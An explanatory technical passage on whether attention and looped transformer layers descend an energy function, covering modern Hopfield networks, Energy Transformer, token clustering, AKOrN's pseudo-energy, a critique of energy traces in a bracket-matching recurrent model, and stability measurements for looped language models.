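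This operation is the softmax, and the positive number β sets its sharpness. As β increases, the weights go from nearly equal to almost entirely on the best match. The layer then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V zⱼ to token i.

If W_V is the identity matrix I, each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens. If W_V = −I, it moves away from that average, and a general matrix can also rotate the direction of movement.

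Two tokens rarely pull on each other equally. Suppose all three matrices are the identity, β is 1, tokens 1 and 2 are the same unit vector, and token 3 is orthogonal to them. Token 1 gives token 3 a weight of 0.155, while token 3 gives token 1 a weight of 0.212. Their scores for each other are equal, but each token's weights are normalized by its own total. A proof in the style of Hopfield's requires Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, so it fails here even with untrained weights.

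Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, asked whether any energy has descent steps that reproduce a transformer's computation. They described several major obstacles and offered techniques to "at least partially address them". Other groups made the problem easier by fixing some of the tokens, redesigning the layer, or studying a simplified layer.

### A memory whose retrieval step is attention

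Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, fixed the tokens that do the pulling. Their network stores patterns x₁ to x_N, which never change, and updates a single state z. Its energy is

E(z) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·z) + ½‖z‖² + constant.

The first term is low when z matches a stored pattern, and the second stops z from growing without limit. The update is

z_new = Σⱼ pⱼ xⱼ,

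where the pⱼ are the softmax weights of the scores β xⱼ·z. This is an attention step with z as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values.

The gradient of E is z − z_new, so the update is a gradient descent step with step size 1. The toy map and the two oscillators overshot when their steps were too long, but this update cannot. The logarithm term, including its minus sign, is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent plane at the current state z. Replacing the term with that plane gives a bowl that touches E at z, lies on or above E everywhere else, and has its lowest point at z_new. The update moves to the bottom of this bowl, so it lowers E by at least ½‖z_new − z‖².

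This inequality means that a large residual forces a large drop in E. Since E has a lower bound, the residuals must shrink to zero. Ramsauer and colleagues prove this, and also that every limit point of a run is a stationary point of E, where the gradient is zero.

A one-dimensional example shows two kinds of fixed point. If the stored patterns are 1 and −1, the update is z_new = tanh(βz). With β = 2, a run that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.197, 0.375, 0.636 and 0.854, and eventually settles at 0.957, close to the stored pattern 1. With β = 0.5, every run ends at 0, the average of the two patterns, which matches neither. In larger memories, the state can also settle on the average of a group of similar patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call such averages metastable states, although they are stable, in that runs that start nearby converge to them.

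The guarantee depends on the patterns staying fixed. In the self-attention that looped networks use, the same tokens supply the queries and the keys, so the patterns change with every update. If the two patterns above are tokens that update each other, again with β = 2, they start at 1 and −1 and are both within 0.01 of zero after eight updates. The memory with fixed patterns would have kept its state at 0.957. Each update still lowers the energy defined by the patterns before that update, but it also changes the patterns, so the next update has a different energy.

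*Energy Transformer* (Hoover, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also states that a modern Hopfield network needs constant keys to run for more than one step. The match with attention is also narrower than the title of Ramsauer and colleagues' paper suggests. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states the equivalence for a layer with a single head (one set of query, key and value matrices) and identity matrices for the projections. With a learned value matrix, the layer transforms the retrieved pattern before passing it on, so its output is no longer the memory's next state.

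The result covers a loop in which one state repeatedly queries a fixed encoding of the puzzle, provided the update has exactly this form, but it does not cover the cells of a Sudoku influencing one another.

### Redesigning attention around an energy

Hoover and colleagues wanted all the tokens to move, so they chose an energy and derived the layer from it. For one head, the attention part is

E_att = −(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β kⱼ·qᵢ), with j ≠ i in the inner sum.

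It is low when each query matches the keys of a few other tokens.

Token i supplies a query in its own term of this formula and a key in the term of every other token, so the gradient has two parts. The first is ordinary attention, with a value matrix that the query and key weights determine. The second, which ordinary attention lacks, arises because moving token i changes how well its key matches the other tokens' queries.

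An example with two tokens shows why the second part is needed. Suppose the tokens are unit vectors in the plane, the keys are the tokens themselves, and each query is its token turned by 90 degrees. If the tokens are aligned, the ordinary part alone pulls each one sideways, so they rotate together forever. The second part pulls equally hard in the opposite direction, so with both parts the tokens stay still. Descent should leave them still, because E_att is zero for every arrangement of these two tokens.

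A transformer block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token separately. Hoover and colleagues give it an energy too, which requires the hidden layer's output weights to be the transpose of its input weights. Their layer's total energy is the sum of the attention and MLP energies, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and the layer applies attention and the MLP in parallel. Ordinary blocks usually apply them one after the other. *YuriiFormer* (2026) interprets that alternation as a splitting scheme, a standard numerical method that takes a step on one energy and then a step on the other.

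The last obstacle is layer normalisation, which rescales each token xᵢ to a standard size before the other operations use it. Write gᵢ for the rescaled token. The update moves xᵢ along −∂E/∂gᵢ, which is not quite the gradient with respect to xᵢ. Hoover and colleagues show that gᵢ is itself the gradient of a convex function of xᵢ, so the matrix Mᵢ of its derivatives has no negative eigenvalues. In continuous time, with the time constant set to 1,

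dE/dt = −Σᵢ (∂E/∂gᵢ)ᵀ Mᵢ (∂E/∂gᵢ) ≤ 0.

This proof does not cover the finite steps that the trained network takes. In image experiments, Hoover and colleagues masked half the patches of each picture, applied one block 12 times, and trained it to restore the missing patches. The network generally did this well, so the constraints do not prevent useful learning.

Later designs similarly tie the value matrix to other weights. *NRGPT* (2025) gives an energy whose gradient is a GPT-style block. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) finds algebraically that a product of the query and key weights replaces the usual value and output weights. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026), keys share weights with values, and queries with outputs. (Energy-Based Transformers, despite the similar name, use a transformer to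 compute an energy for each candidate answer.)

### Clusters of tokens, and a reversed sign

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, kept ordinary attention and simplified what surrounds it. Their tokens are unit vectors that move in continuous time, with one head and no MLP. In the main model, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity:

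dzᵢ/dt = Proj(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ zⱼ),

where Proj is the same projection as in AKOrN. Their interaction energy, up to a constant factor, is

G = (1/2β) Σᵢⱼ exp(β zᵢ·zⱼ).

Let Nᵢ be the total that token i divides by in its softmax. The gradient of G with respect to token i, taken along the sphere, is Nᵢ times the token's velocity, so

dG/dt = Σᵢ Nᵢ ‖dzᵢ/dt‖² ≥ 0.

G rises because Geshkovski and colleagues omit the minus sign that Hopfield put in front of his energy. Its negative, −G, falls, so −G is the quantity to compare with the other energies.

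The proof also covers pulls that are not mutual. Each token climbs the same G at its own rate, 1/Nᵢ, and G still rises because every rate is positive. Geshkovski and colleagues describe this as a gradient flow with a modified metric. They extend it to learned matrices if W_QᵀW_K is symmetric and W_V equals it, so again the value matrix cannot be chosen independently. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) gives a rigorous version for continuous distributions of tokens and proves convergence to stationary states, at least along subsequences.

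G is highest when all the tokens coincide. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends there, whatever the value of β. That outcome would be useless for a Sudoku network, because a decoder could not assign different digits to different cells if all 81 tokens were identical. The simplified model has no input term to keep the tokens apart.

With a large β, however, the collapse can take extremely long. In simulations, the tokens quickly gather into a few clusters, which then merge slowly, pair by pair. Geshkovski and colleagues call this long intermediate stage metastable, meaning long-lived but temporary, and could not yet explain it theoretically. Ramsauer and colleagues use the same word for states that are permanent.

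The slowness comes from the small attention weights between widely separated tokens. For two tokens at an angle p, the angle closes at a rate of 2A₁₂ sin p, where A₁₂ is the weight each token gives the other. With β = 10 and the tokens 10 degrees apart, the angle closes at about 9 degrees per unit of time. At 90 degrees apart, the weight is 0.000045 and the rate falls to about 0.005 degrees per unit of time. G is then almost flat, although the tokens are far from their final state.

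Geshkovski and colleagues also looked for clusters in ALBERT, a trained language model that uses the same weights in every layer. They plotted the dot products between all pairs of tokens in one Wikipedia paragraph. More and more of these dot products approached 1 over 24 layers, and running the model for 48 layers strengthened the effect. Real networks can therefore cluster in a similar way, though one paragraph is weak evidence, and ALBERT has multiple heads and MLP layers, which the theory omits.

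*HYPER-SET* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2026) is designed to prevent collapse, so its attention energy has a plus sign in front of the logarithm, and descending that energy pushes tokens apart. A separate MLP energy draws each token towards learned directions. A falling attention energy therefore means that tokens are spreading out in HYPER-SET, but that queries and keys are aligning in the Energy Transformer.

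### Differentiating the attention pseudo-energy

Takashiro and colleagues place their pseudo-energy "in close relation" to the energy of Geshkovski and colleagues. It is AKOrN's formula with the attention matrix A supplying the couplings J:

E(z|c) = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ zᵢ·zⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ·zᵢ.

They pair it with an update that leaves out their model's MLP:

dzᵢ/dt = Ωᵢzᵢ + Proj(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ W zⱼ + cᵢ).

W is the value matrix (in their notation, its transpose), and Ωᵢ makes token i rotate. Whether E falls along this update is a matter of calculus. Hold the input fixed and define

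- sᵢ = Σⱼ ½(Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢ) zⱼ + cᵢ, the direction in which E would fall fastest if J stayed fixed and the tokens could leave the sphere
- aᵢ = Σⱼ ½(Jᵢⱼ − Jⱼᵢ) zⱼ, the part of the pull that is not mutual
- bᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ (W − I) zⱼ, the part that the value matrix adds.

The pull on token i is then sᵢ + aᵢ + bᵢ, and dE/dt is the sum of five terms.

| Term in dE/dt | Where it comes from | When it cannot raise E |
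|---|---|---|
| −Σᵢ ‖Proj(sᵢ)‖² | Descent on E with J held fixed | Always |
| −Σᵢ Proj(sᵢ)·aᵢ | Pulls that are not mutual | J is symmetric |
| −Σᵢ Proj(sᵢ)·bᵢ | A value matrix in the update but not in E | W is the identity |
| −Σᵢ sᵢ·Ωᵢzᵢ | Rotation | All tokens share one Ω, and Ωcᵢ = 0 |
| −½ Σᵢⱼ (dJᵢⱼ/dt) zᵢ·zⱼ | Attention weights that change with the state | J is constant |

Only the first term has a fixed sign in general. The conditions in the last column are sufficient but not necessary, because the terms can also be negative or cancel in a particular run when those conditions don't hold.

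The second term arises because E depends only on the average of Jᵢⱼ and Jⱼᵢ, while the update uses each separately. The third term can make E rise instead of fall. If W is −I and there is no input, the tokens push each other apart, which raises E as long as J stays fixed. Miyato and colleagues avoid this particular mismatch because the couplings in their energy are matrices that already include the value weights. The rotation term made E rise for the two oscillators with different natural frequencies.

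The changing attention weights can raise E even when everything else is as simple as possible. Take two tokens with identity matrices, no input and no rotation, which is the model of Geshkovski and colleagues. For two tokens J is symmetric, so only the first and last terms remain, and

E = −1 + (1 − cos p) A₁₂.

With β = 4 and the tokens starting 90 degrees apart, they move steadily together and −G falls throughout. E starts at −0.982, rises to −0.930 when the tokens are 47 degrees apart, and then falls to −1 as they meet. At the start, the term from the changing weights is nearly four times as large as the guaranteed descent and has the opposite sign.

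Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so without an input, E is minus half the sum, over all tokens, of the weighted average similarity between a token and the tokens it attends to, including itself. At 90 degrees, each token gives 98 percent of its attention to itself, and its similarity to itself is 1. As the tokens approach each other, some attention shifts to the other token, whose similarity is still below 1, so the average first drops, which raises E, and then recovers.

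E is therefore a poor measure of the number of clusters. Suppose that 81 tokens form nine tight clusters of nine, far enough apart for each token to attend almost entirely to its own cluster. E is then close to −40.5, and it is also −40.5 if all 81 tokens merge into one cluster. Only the nine-cluster arrangement could represent a solved board, with one cluster for each digit. G is about nine times as large for the single cluster, so it does distinguish the two cases.

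The model that Takashiro and colleagues train departs further from the formula. It computes attention from zᵢ + cᵢ instead of zᵢ, so the input to one cell affects the attention weights and the updates to other cells. The explicit input term in E links each input only to its own token. The model then passes the result through an MLP before projecting it. E has no term for the MLP, and the weights into the MLP's hidden layer are not tied to the weights out of it. Once the MLP sets the direction of the update, even the guaranteed first term in the table is replaced by one that can have either sign.

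The steps are also still finite. The step size γ starts small, at 0.1, but it is learned, as in AKOrN, so it can change during training.

Miyato and colleagues doubt that their energy is proper under attention, and Takashiro and colleagues use theirs as a visual aid. Neither group proves that its energy falls under attention.

### The price of symmetry

A scalar that isn't guaranteed to decrease may still do so in practice. Miyato and colleagues found that the energy of AKOrN decreases "relatively stably" without symmetric couplings. On Sudoku boards like those in training, the energy fluctuated between updates but roughly reached a minimum after about 32 updates, twice the number used in training. On harder boards, it kept falling. Their plot connects the troughs of the curve with a solid line, which makes the trend easier to see than the rises between troughs.

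Miyato and colleagues report that the unconstrained models did better on every task they tried. In their symmetric version of AKOrN for Sudoku, they used one matrix for both queries and keys and a symmetric matrix for the values. Hu and colleagues tested their own design and the Energy Transformer on the harder boards, but they also trained on harder boards, so their scores are not comparable with Miyato and colleagues' scores.

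| Percentage of boards solved | Miyato and colleagues, boards like those in training | Miyato and colleagues, harder boards | Hu and colleagues, harder boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layer with ordinary attention | 99.7 | 14.1 | 49.3 |
| AKOrN | 99.8 | 16.6 | – |
| Symmetric AKOrN | 84.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Energy Transformer | 1.0 | 0.0 | Failed to learn |
| HYPER-SET | – | – | 54.7 |

The scores from Miyato and colleagues are for 16 updates, and the symmetric AKOrN score excludes a training run that got stuck. Both symmetric models fitted even the training boards poorly, so the constraints made the task harder to learn.

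Symmetric AKOrN still lacks a proven energy guarantee. The result of Geshkovski and colleagues requires the value matrix to equal W_QᵀW_K, and symmetry alone does not satisfy this. The model's attention weights also still change with the state. The comparison therefore measures the performance lost by imposing one kind of symmetry, which may differ from the loss under a true guarantee.

HYPER-SET is evidence that a layer derived from an energy can compete with an ordinary transformer layer. It uses an MLP with tied weights and both parts of the attention gradient. On Sudoku, it beat the ordinary looped transformer while using 5.2 million parameters to the transformer's 7.2 million. The Energy Transformer has similar constraints and failed on the same boards, so symmetry alone cannot explain its failure. Hu and colleagues attribute HYPER-SET's advantage to the better assumptions behind its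 energy, but the two energy-based designs differ in several ways, including the sign of the attention energy.

HYPER-SET scored slightly higher than the looped transformer on three smaller image datasets. But on ImageNet-1K, with about 2.4 million parameters each, HYPER-SET scored 62.8 percent and the looped transformer scored 66.9 percent. A wider HYPER-SET with 3.4 million parameters reached 66.2 percent. The Energy Transformer scored 34.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that HYPER-SET's built-in structure may limit how well it scales to large datasets.

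HYPER-SET also gives up part of its guarantee, because a small network chooses the step sizes from the update number and the initial tokens, with no constraint that they be positive or small. The energy still fell in experiments on Sudoku and the image dataset CIFAR-10, but as with AKOrN, this result is empirical. On CIFAR-10, learned step sizes gave 90.1 percent accuracy, compared with 81.5 percent for fixed steps of 0.1 and 25.8 percent for fixed steps of 0.5.

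### Combining a guarantee with accuracy

Some departures matter more for accuracy than others. AKOrN solved 16.6 percent of harder Sudoku boards after 16 updates with or without rotation. After 128 updates, it solved 51.7 percent with rotation and 49.6 percent without. A designer who cares only about single-run accuracy could drop the rotation term with little loss, though rotation matters when choosing among runs by their energy. The MLP is harder to remove, because Takashiro and colleagues found that adding one substantially improved their AKOrN and plain attention models on mazes larger than those in training. They did not test a tied MLP like those of Hoover and Hu, which would keep an energy.

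A layer derived from an energy E can still be guaranteed to lower E when its steps are finite. The network can compute E after each proposed step and halve the step until E falls. Away from stationary points, this always succeeds because the step direction leads downhill. The check requires extra evaluations of E, and it may reduce accuracy if the network relies on steps that the check would shorten.

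The same check would not work for the attention pseudo-energy E. In the example with two tokens and β = 4, E rises at the start however short the step is, so a rule that rejected every rise would keep the tokens at 90 degrees. The rise does not indicate a fault in the dynamics, since −G falls throughout.

Researchers who keep an unconstrained model for its accuracy can still measure how far it is from consistently lowering E. If the model has no MLP and computes its couplings from the tokens alone, every quantity in the table of five terms is available during a run. Researchers can plot the terms separately to see whether E falls because of the guaranteed term or because the others happen to lower it. This split no longer applies with an MLP, but researchers can still use the values of E in an energy trace to count how often E rises on easy and hard inputs.

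## A case study: energy traces in a model that matches brackets

Counting the rises in an energy trace checks whether the scalar tends to fall. Takashiro and colleagues use their traces more ambitiously, to infer what each layer of a network tracks from the levels where the curve settles. Their network matches brackets, a task simple enough that anyone can work out what the network must store at each moment, which makes it a good test of that inference.

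### Five updates for every token

Unlike the Sudoku networks, the fast-slow recurrent model (FSRM) receives its input as a stream, one token at a time. When token s arrives, an encoder turns it into an input cₛ, and the network updates its state T times with that input:

zₛ(t+1) = f(zₛ(t); cₛ), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

The last state for one token is the first state for the next,

zₛ₊₁(0) = zₛ(T),

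and nothing resets it in between. The "slow" clock in the model's name counts tokens, and the "fast" clock counts updates. T is 5 for the bracket task. With T = 1, FSRM would be an ordinary recurrent network. The state has a fixed size however long the stream gets, so the network can't store the whole stream and has to keep whatever later answers will need.

The default update map is AKOrN with an added MLP, so the scalar is a pseudo-energy. For bracket matching, Takashiro and colleagues stack two such layers. The first layer updates five times on the current token. Its output joins a queue holding its last four outputs, and the second layer then updates five times on that queue. A classifier predicts the answer from the second layer alone.

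### The bracket task

A Dyck language is the set of strings in which every bracket closes properly. In Dyck-(30,5) there are 30 types of bracket, and at most five brackets can be open at once. Four types are punctuation pairs, and the other 26 are letter pairs, with the capital as the opening bracket and the lowercase as the closing one. After each token, the network must output the closing bracket that matches the most recent bracket still open, or a star if none is open. It does not have to predict opening brackets, because any type could come next.

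For the string ([]{}), the correct answers are:

| Token | ( | [ | ] | { | } | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets open (depth) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | ) | ] | ) | } | ) | star |

After the third and fifth tokens, the answer depends on the round bracket at the start. In general, the network needs the types of all the open brackets, in order.

Takashiro and colleagues trained their model on 10,000 random strings of 10 to 40 tokens, then tested it on longer random strings and on strings with a more regular pattern. A 1-regular run leaves one or more brackets open and then repeats a single pair, as in [()()()(. Every second answer in this example is the square bracket, however long ago it opened. A network that has lost this information can still get the other answers right, so it scores 50 percent.

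In an earlier version of the paper, three comparison models eventually dropped to that level: a Transformer, an LSTM (an older recurrent design) and Mamba-2 (a newer one). FSRM stayed near 100 percent on runs of up to 2,560 tokens. On random strings, only the Transformer did badly, which suggests that random strings rarely test long memory. In the current version, FSRM's accuracy is about 80 percent on strings of up to 100,000 tokens, 2,500 times the length of the longest training string.

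### The traces

The published bracket traces come from a 5-regular run, which repeats a block of five opening brackets and the five that close them. If the run keeps to the depth limit, each block starts with no brackets open, and the depth goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. In the earlier version's example of a 2-regular run, each block uses one bracket type, as in (()), so the type can change between blocks while the depths repeat.

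In the first layer, the pseudo-energy spikes when a token arrives and then settles. Its level depends on the bracket type and on whether the token opens or closes. In the second layer, the level follows the nesting depth and is largely the same across bracket types. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the second layer "abstracts away from token identity" and works at a higher structural level.

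The paper plots the same kind of scalar for DoorKey-16x16, a small navigation game in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 16-by-16 grid. The agent receives a reward only at the end. It sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, makes ten updates per observation, and was trained on 5-by-5 grids. In the plotted episode, the energy changes around task events and large changes in the agent's view. The earlier version of the paper interpreted such fluctuations as the agent's level of "frustration". The current version drops that interpretation and calls the trace a compact diagnostic.

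### How the input shapes the curve

When a new token arrives, c changes before z has moved at all. Through its input term, E therefore jumps by

−Σᵢ (cᵢ,new − cᵢ,old)·zᵢ,

plus whatever the new input does to the attention weights.

This is enough to produce a spike that settles. For example, consider a single unit vector with no couplings and no rotation, which each update turns towards its input with a step size of 0.5. If it has already lined up with an input of length 1, E is −1. When a new input of length 1 arrives at right angles to the old one, E jumps to 0 at once. Over the next five updates it falls to −0.447, −0.773, −0.929, −0.981 and −0.995, by which point the vector has almost no trace of the previous input.

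If the new input had length 1.5, the vector would settle near −1.5 instead. Different tokens can therefore have different levels just because their embeddings, the vectors the encoder assigns to them, have different lengths. A bracket's type and direction (opening or closing) together identify the token, so the first layer's settled level is a function of the current token. The same is true of the toy vector, which has no learning or memory, so this is weak evidence that the layer has learned anything about matching brackets.

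The second layer's result is more interesting because the depth depends on more than the current token. But the layer's input covers the last four tokens, and in a 5-regular run these determine the depth exactly at six of the ten positions in the cycle. Two closings followed by two openings, for instance, occur only at depth 2. The exceptions are the fourth and fifth openings, where the last four tokens are all openings, and the fourth and fifth closings, where they are all closings. Some of the depth-dependent level could therefore come from the input term.

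Plotting the coupling sum and the input sum of E separately would help settle this, although the attention weights in the coupling sum also depend on the input. The earlier version defines the scalar differently, as −½ Σᵢ zᵢ·yᵢ, where yᵢ is the combined output of attention and the MLP. That formula has no separate input term, but the input still affects yᵢ. Both versions describe the bracket traces in almost the same words. If Takashiro and colleagues recomputed the curves, the pattern does not depend on which of the two formulas is used.

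The same problem is easier to see in the DoorKey trace. A large change in the agent's view is a large change in c, so E would probably move even if the agent had not learned what keys do. Picking up a key or opening a door also changes the view, so a fair test would compare view changes of equal size, some with a task event and some without.

### Paths through the state space

Takashiro and colleagues also plot the states themselves using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects them onto the few directions where they vary most. Over a 5-regular run of 2,560 tokens, the second layer's states form a spring-shaped curve ordered by depth, with opening and closing states in different places. Mamba-2's states on the same kind of run form a diffuse, overlapping cloud. In DoorKey, states from 30 episodes cluster around events such as picking up the key, whichever route the agent took.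 Thirty episodes are better evidence than a trace of one episode, but the clusters could still partly reflect what the agent sees at those events.

The PCA plots support the claim about depth more strongly than the energy trace does, because they show where the states lie rather than one number per state. But they come from the same repeating pattern, and PCA picks out the largest variation, which may not be the variation that determines the answer. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) replaced parts of small Dyck transformers with simplified versions, using clustering or singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. The simplified models matched the originals fairly well on familiar kinds of strings but less well on strings that tested generalisation. Long-range generalisation is the main achievement claimed for FSRM, so a PCA projection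 may leave out the variation that matters most.

### Probes and other cores

The best evidence that FSRM stores its brackets comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's states while the network itself stays unchanged. Takashiro and colleagues trained probes to identify the type of every open bracket, with a separate output for each position in the stack. They trained the probes on states from strings of 10 to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 2,560 tokens. Guessing would be right one time in 30.

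The probes recovered the types at all five positions from FSRM's states. From the comparison models' states, they mostly recovered only the most recent open bracket, or did worse the longer a bracket had been open. Only the most recent open bracket determines the current answer, so FSRM stores the rest of the stack for later. The test left out brackets that had only just arrived, so the probes could not succeed by reading the current input.

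A harder test kept the strings at their training lengths but had up to ten brackets open at once, twice the training limit. The probes' outputs needed retraining to cover the extra positions, but the network was unchanged. FSRM again did better than the comparison models. Because the probes' outputs were retrained, this result shows that the states contain the information, but not that FSRM's own classifier could use it.

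None of these probes predicts depth. The test skips empty stack positions, so a probe never has to recognise one, and a network could pass without representing how many brackets are open. The claim that FSRM retains bracket types over thousands of tokens rests on the probes, while the claim that its second layer is organised by depth rests on the PCA paths and the energy trace. Only the trace supports the claim that this layer abstracts away from token identity.

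That last claim also conflicts with how the model works. The classifier must choose among 30 closing brackets using only the second layer, so that layer must carry the type of at least the most recent open bracket. But E may not reflect that type. If the couplings are fixed and there is no input, rotating every vector in the same way leaves E unchanged, so a network could store the bracket type in the vectors' shared direction without affecting E. Even if E doesn't vary with bracket type, the layer may still hold a lot of information about types.

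Takashiro and colleagues also replaced AKOrN with other update maps, or cores. They compared 13 cores with 1.2 to 1.4 million parameters each on strings of 1,280 to 2,560 tokens. The successful cores generally mixed information in a way that depended on the current state, and they had an MLP or similar operation that mixed the features within each token. An LSTM with an added MLP was competitive with the transformer-based cores. The formula for E does not apply to an LSTM, which has no table of couplings between unit vectors, so a network can evidently do well without an energy like AKOrN's.

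This weakens an argument in the earlier version, where an LSTM core did worse than AKOrN on mazes, which Takashiro and colleagues took as a sign that self-organisation was crucial. In the current version, they say that only models that generalise have the organised structure, and they support this with PCA plots labelled with each model's accuracy. They give no matching energy traces for the models that failed, so we can't tell whether E would distinguish good models from bad ones.

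### From separate levels to a representation of depth

The trace does show depth in a weak sense, because if each depth has its own range of E, anyone who knows the state and the input can compute E and read off the depth. The pattern is also more specific than ten arbitrary levels would be. Depths 1 to 4 each occur twice in the cycle, once on the way up and once on the way down, and the two levels for each depth are neighbours. If the ten levels fell in random order, the chance of this happening for all four depths would be only 1 in 315. But comparing with random order makes the pattern look more surprising than it is, since the PCA plot suggests that states with similar depths already lie near one another, and any smooth function tends to give similar values to nearby states.

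There is a more serious problem with the choice of run. Consider a counter that leaks: at each token it loses 10 percent of its total, then adds 1 for an opening bracket or subtracts 1 for a closing one. On a long 5-regular run, it settles into this cycle:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an opening | – | −1.32 | −0.19 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| After a closing | −2.57 | −1.75 | −0.83 | 0.19 | 1.32 | – |

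Each depth has its own range, and the ranges are in the right order, so a plot of this counter would look clearly organised by depth. But if four brackets stay open while a single pair repeats, the true depth alternates between 5 and 4, and the counter gradually drifts until it alternates between 0.53 and −0.53, which correspond to depths 3 and 2 in the table. This happens because the counter tracks recent history, which correlates with depth in a 5-regular run.

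FSRM must retain more than a leaky counter does, or it would fail on long 1-regular runs. It is still unclear what its scalar, E, measures. Tracing E on 1-regular runs that start with different numbers of unclosed brackets would show whether it stays at the right level for thousands of tokens or drifts. Random strings would also help, because their last few tokens don't reveal the depth.

Even a scalar that tracked depth perfectly might track something that the network doesn't use. Two studies of bracket transformers reached opposite results on whether the network uses its depth representation. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained probes for depth and then removed the main direction they relied on from the network's final states. The share of strings with every answer right fell to nearly zero, while removing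 random directions had no effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could also read depth from their networks, but removing the depth directions barely changed accuracy. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection.

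The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Singh used strings that interleave several independent sets of brackets, where depth decides the answer because a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Sharma and colleagues used strings in which brackets of different types must nest properly, so the network needs the type of the most recent open one. FSRM's task is much closer to Sharma's task, since depth on its own matters only for deciding when to output a star. But a transformer can look back at the original bracket, while FSRM has to hold the whole stack in its state and may need something like depth to keep it in order. The transformer results make it unsafe to assume that FSRM uses depth, but they do not show that it doesn't.

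### The missing comparisons

Takashiro and colleagues repeated the bracket experiments with three random seeds, gave the cores similar numbers of parameters and tried several learning rates for each. They also ran the same probes on the comparison models, and the results suggest that the probes probably could not extract the stack from just any network's states. These checks mainly strengthen the claims about accuracy and memory. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, added a control task for their depth probes. Accuracy on it was near random, so the probes were probably not just memorising. The FSRM study reports no such control task.

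Much less evidence supports the energy traces. The easiest comparison would be to test an untrained FSRM on the same 5-regular run. A repeating input can push even an untrained network into a repeating cycle of states, and E might take distinct levels along that cycle. If the untrained network's levels were also sorted by depth, training could not explain the sorting.

A second comparison would keep the trained network and replace E with a quadratic form such as −½ Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ zᵢ·zⱼ, where the entries of B are random. If most choices of B separated the depths about as well as E, the result would reflect the arrangement of the states rather than anything specific to AKOrN's energy. If E did much better than nearly all of them, there would be a reason to study E in particular. The paper reports neither comparison.

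It also reports no experiment that changes the state directly, though such experiments are possible in recurrent reasoners. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) changed one oscillating component of a network's state once and then let the normal updates continue. Removing the component made the network settle sooner without changing its answer. For FSRM, one could move a second-layer state from the depth-3 region to the depth-2 region while brackets of different types are open. If the layer uses depth to find its place in the stack, the network should begin to answer with the next bracket down. If its answers stay the same, the levels in the trace would still describe the state, but the result would be evidence against the network using depth to match brackets.

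## Measurements of residuals, step sizes and stability in looped language models

Looped language models have no agreed energy formula, so researchers monitor them with numbers computed from the updates, the decoded outputs or the response to a small disturbance. These measurements work for any architecture and avoid one problem of the bracket traces, where the input enters E directly. Their values still depend on the size of the state, the number of loops and where in the loop researchers take them.

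### Six measurements

In this section, Δ(k) = z(k+1) − z(k) denotes the step that one update makes, and p(k) denotes the decoder's next-token probabilities after k updates. The, gap after k updates between a run and a copy that started from a slightly different point is δ(k).

| Measurement | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Relative residual | ‖f(z; x) − z‖ / ‖z‖ | How far the next update moves the state, compared with the state's size |
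| Step angle | Cosine of the angle between Δ(k) and Δ(k−1) | 1 for straight motion, 0 for a right-angled turn, −1 for a reversal |
| Second difference | ‖Δ(k) − Δ(k−1)‖ | How much the step itself has changed |
| KL divergence | Σ p(k) log [p(k) / p(k−1)], summed over tokens | How much the prediction has changed |
| Spectral radius | Largest absolute eigenvalue of J, the matrix of f's partial derivatives | Whether small disturbances at a fixed point eventually die out |
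| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | (1/k) log [‖δ(k)‖ / ‖δ(0)‖] | Average growth (positive) or shrinkage (negative) of a disturbance over k updates |

An ordinary run is enough to measure the first four, although the KL divergence requires running the decoder after every loop. For example, if a model is choosing between two tokens and their probabilities move from 90 and 10 percent to 89 and 11 percent, the KL divergence is 0.00054.

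The last two describe how the update responds to a disturbance. For a language model, J is too large to write out, so researchers estimate its spectral radius by power iteration. They pick a random direction v, compute Jv, rescale the result to length one and repeat. Automatic differentiation computes Jv without building J. Over many multiplications, the average growth per multiplication approaches the spectral radius.

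A disturbance can grow a lot before it shrinks, even when the spectral radius is below 1. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example of a matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of length 1 along the second coordinate grows to length 5.1 after one update and 19 after ten, and first drops below 1 at the 55th. Its Lyapunov exponent is positive for the first 54 updates, which is more updates than most looped language models run.

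Even without such growth, convergence can be slow. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that if each update multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L, the distance after T loops is at most L^T times the starting distance. After 32 loops, at most about 3 percent of the distance remains with L = 0.9, but about 72 percent can remain with L = 0.99.

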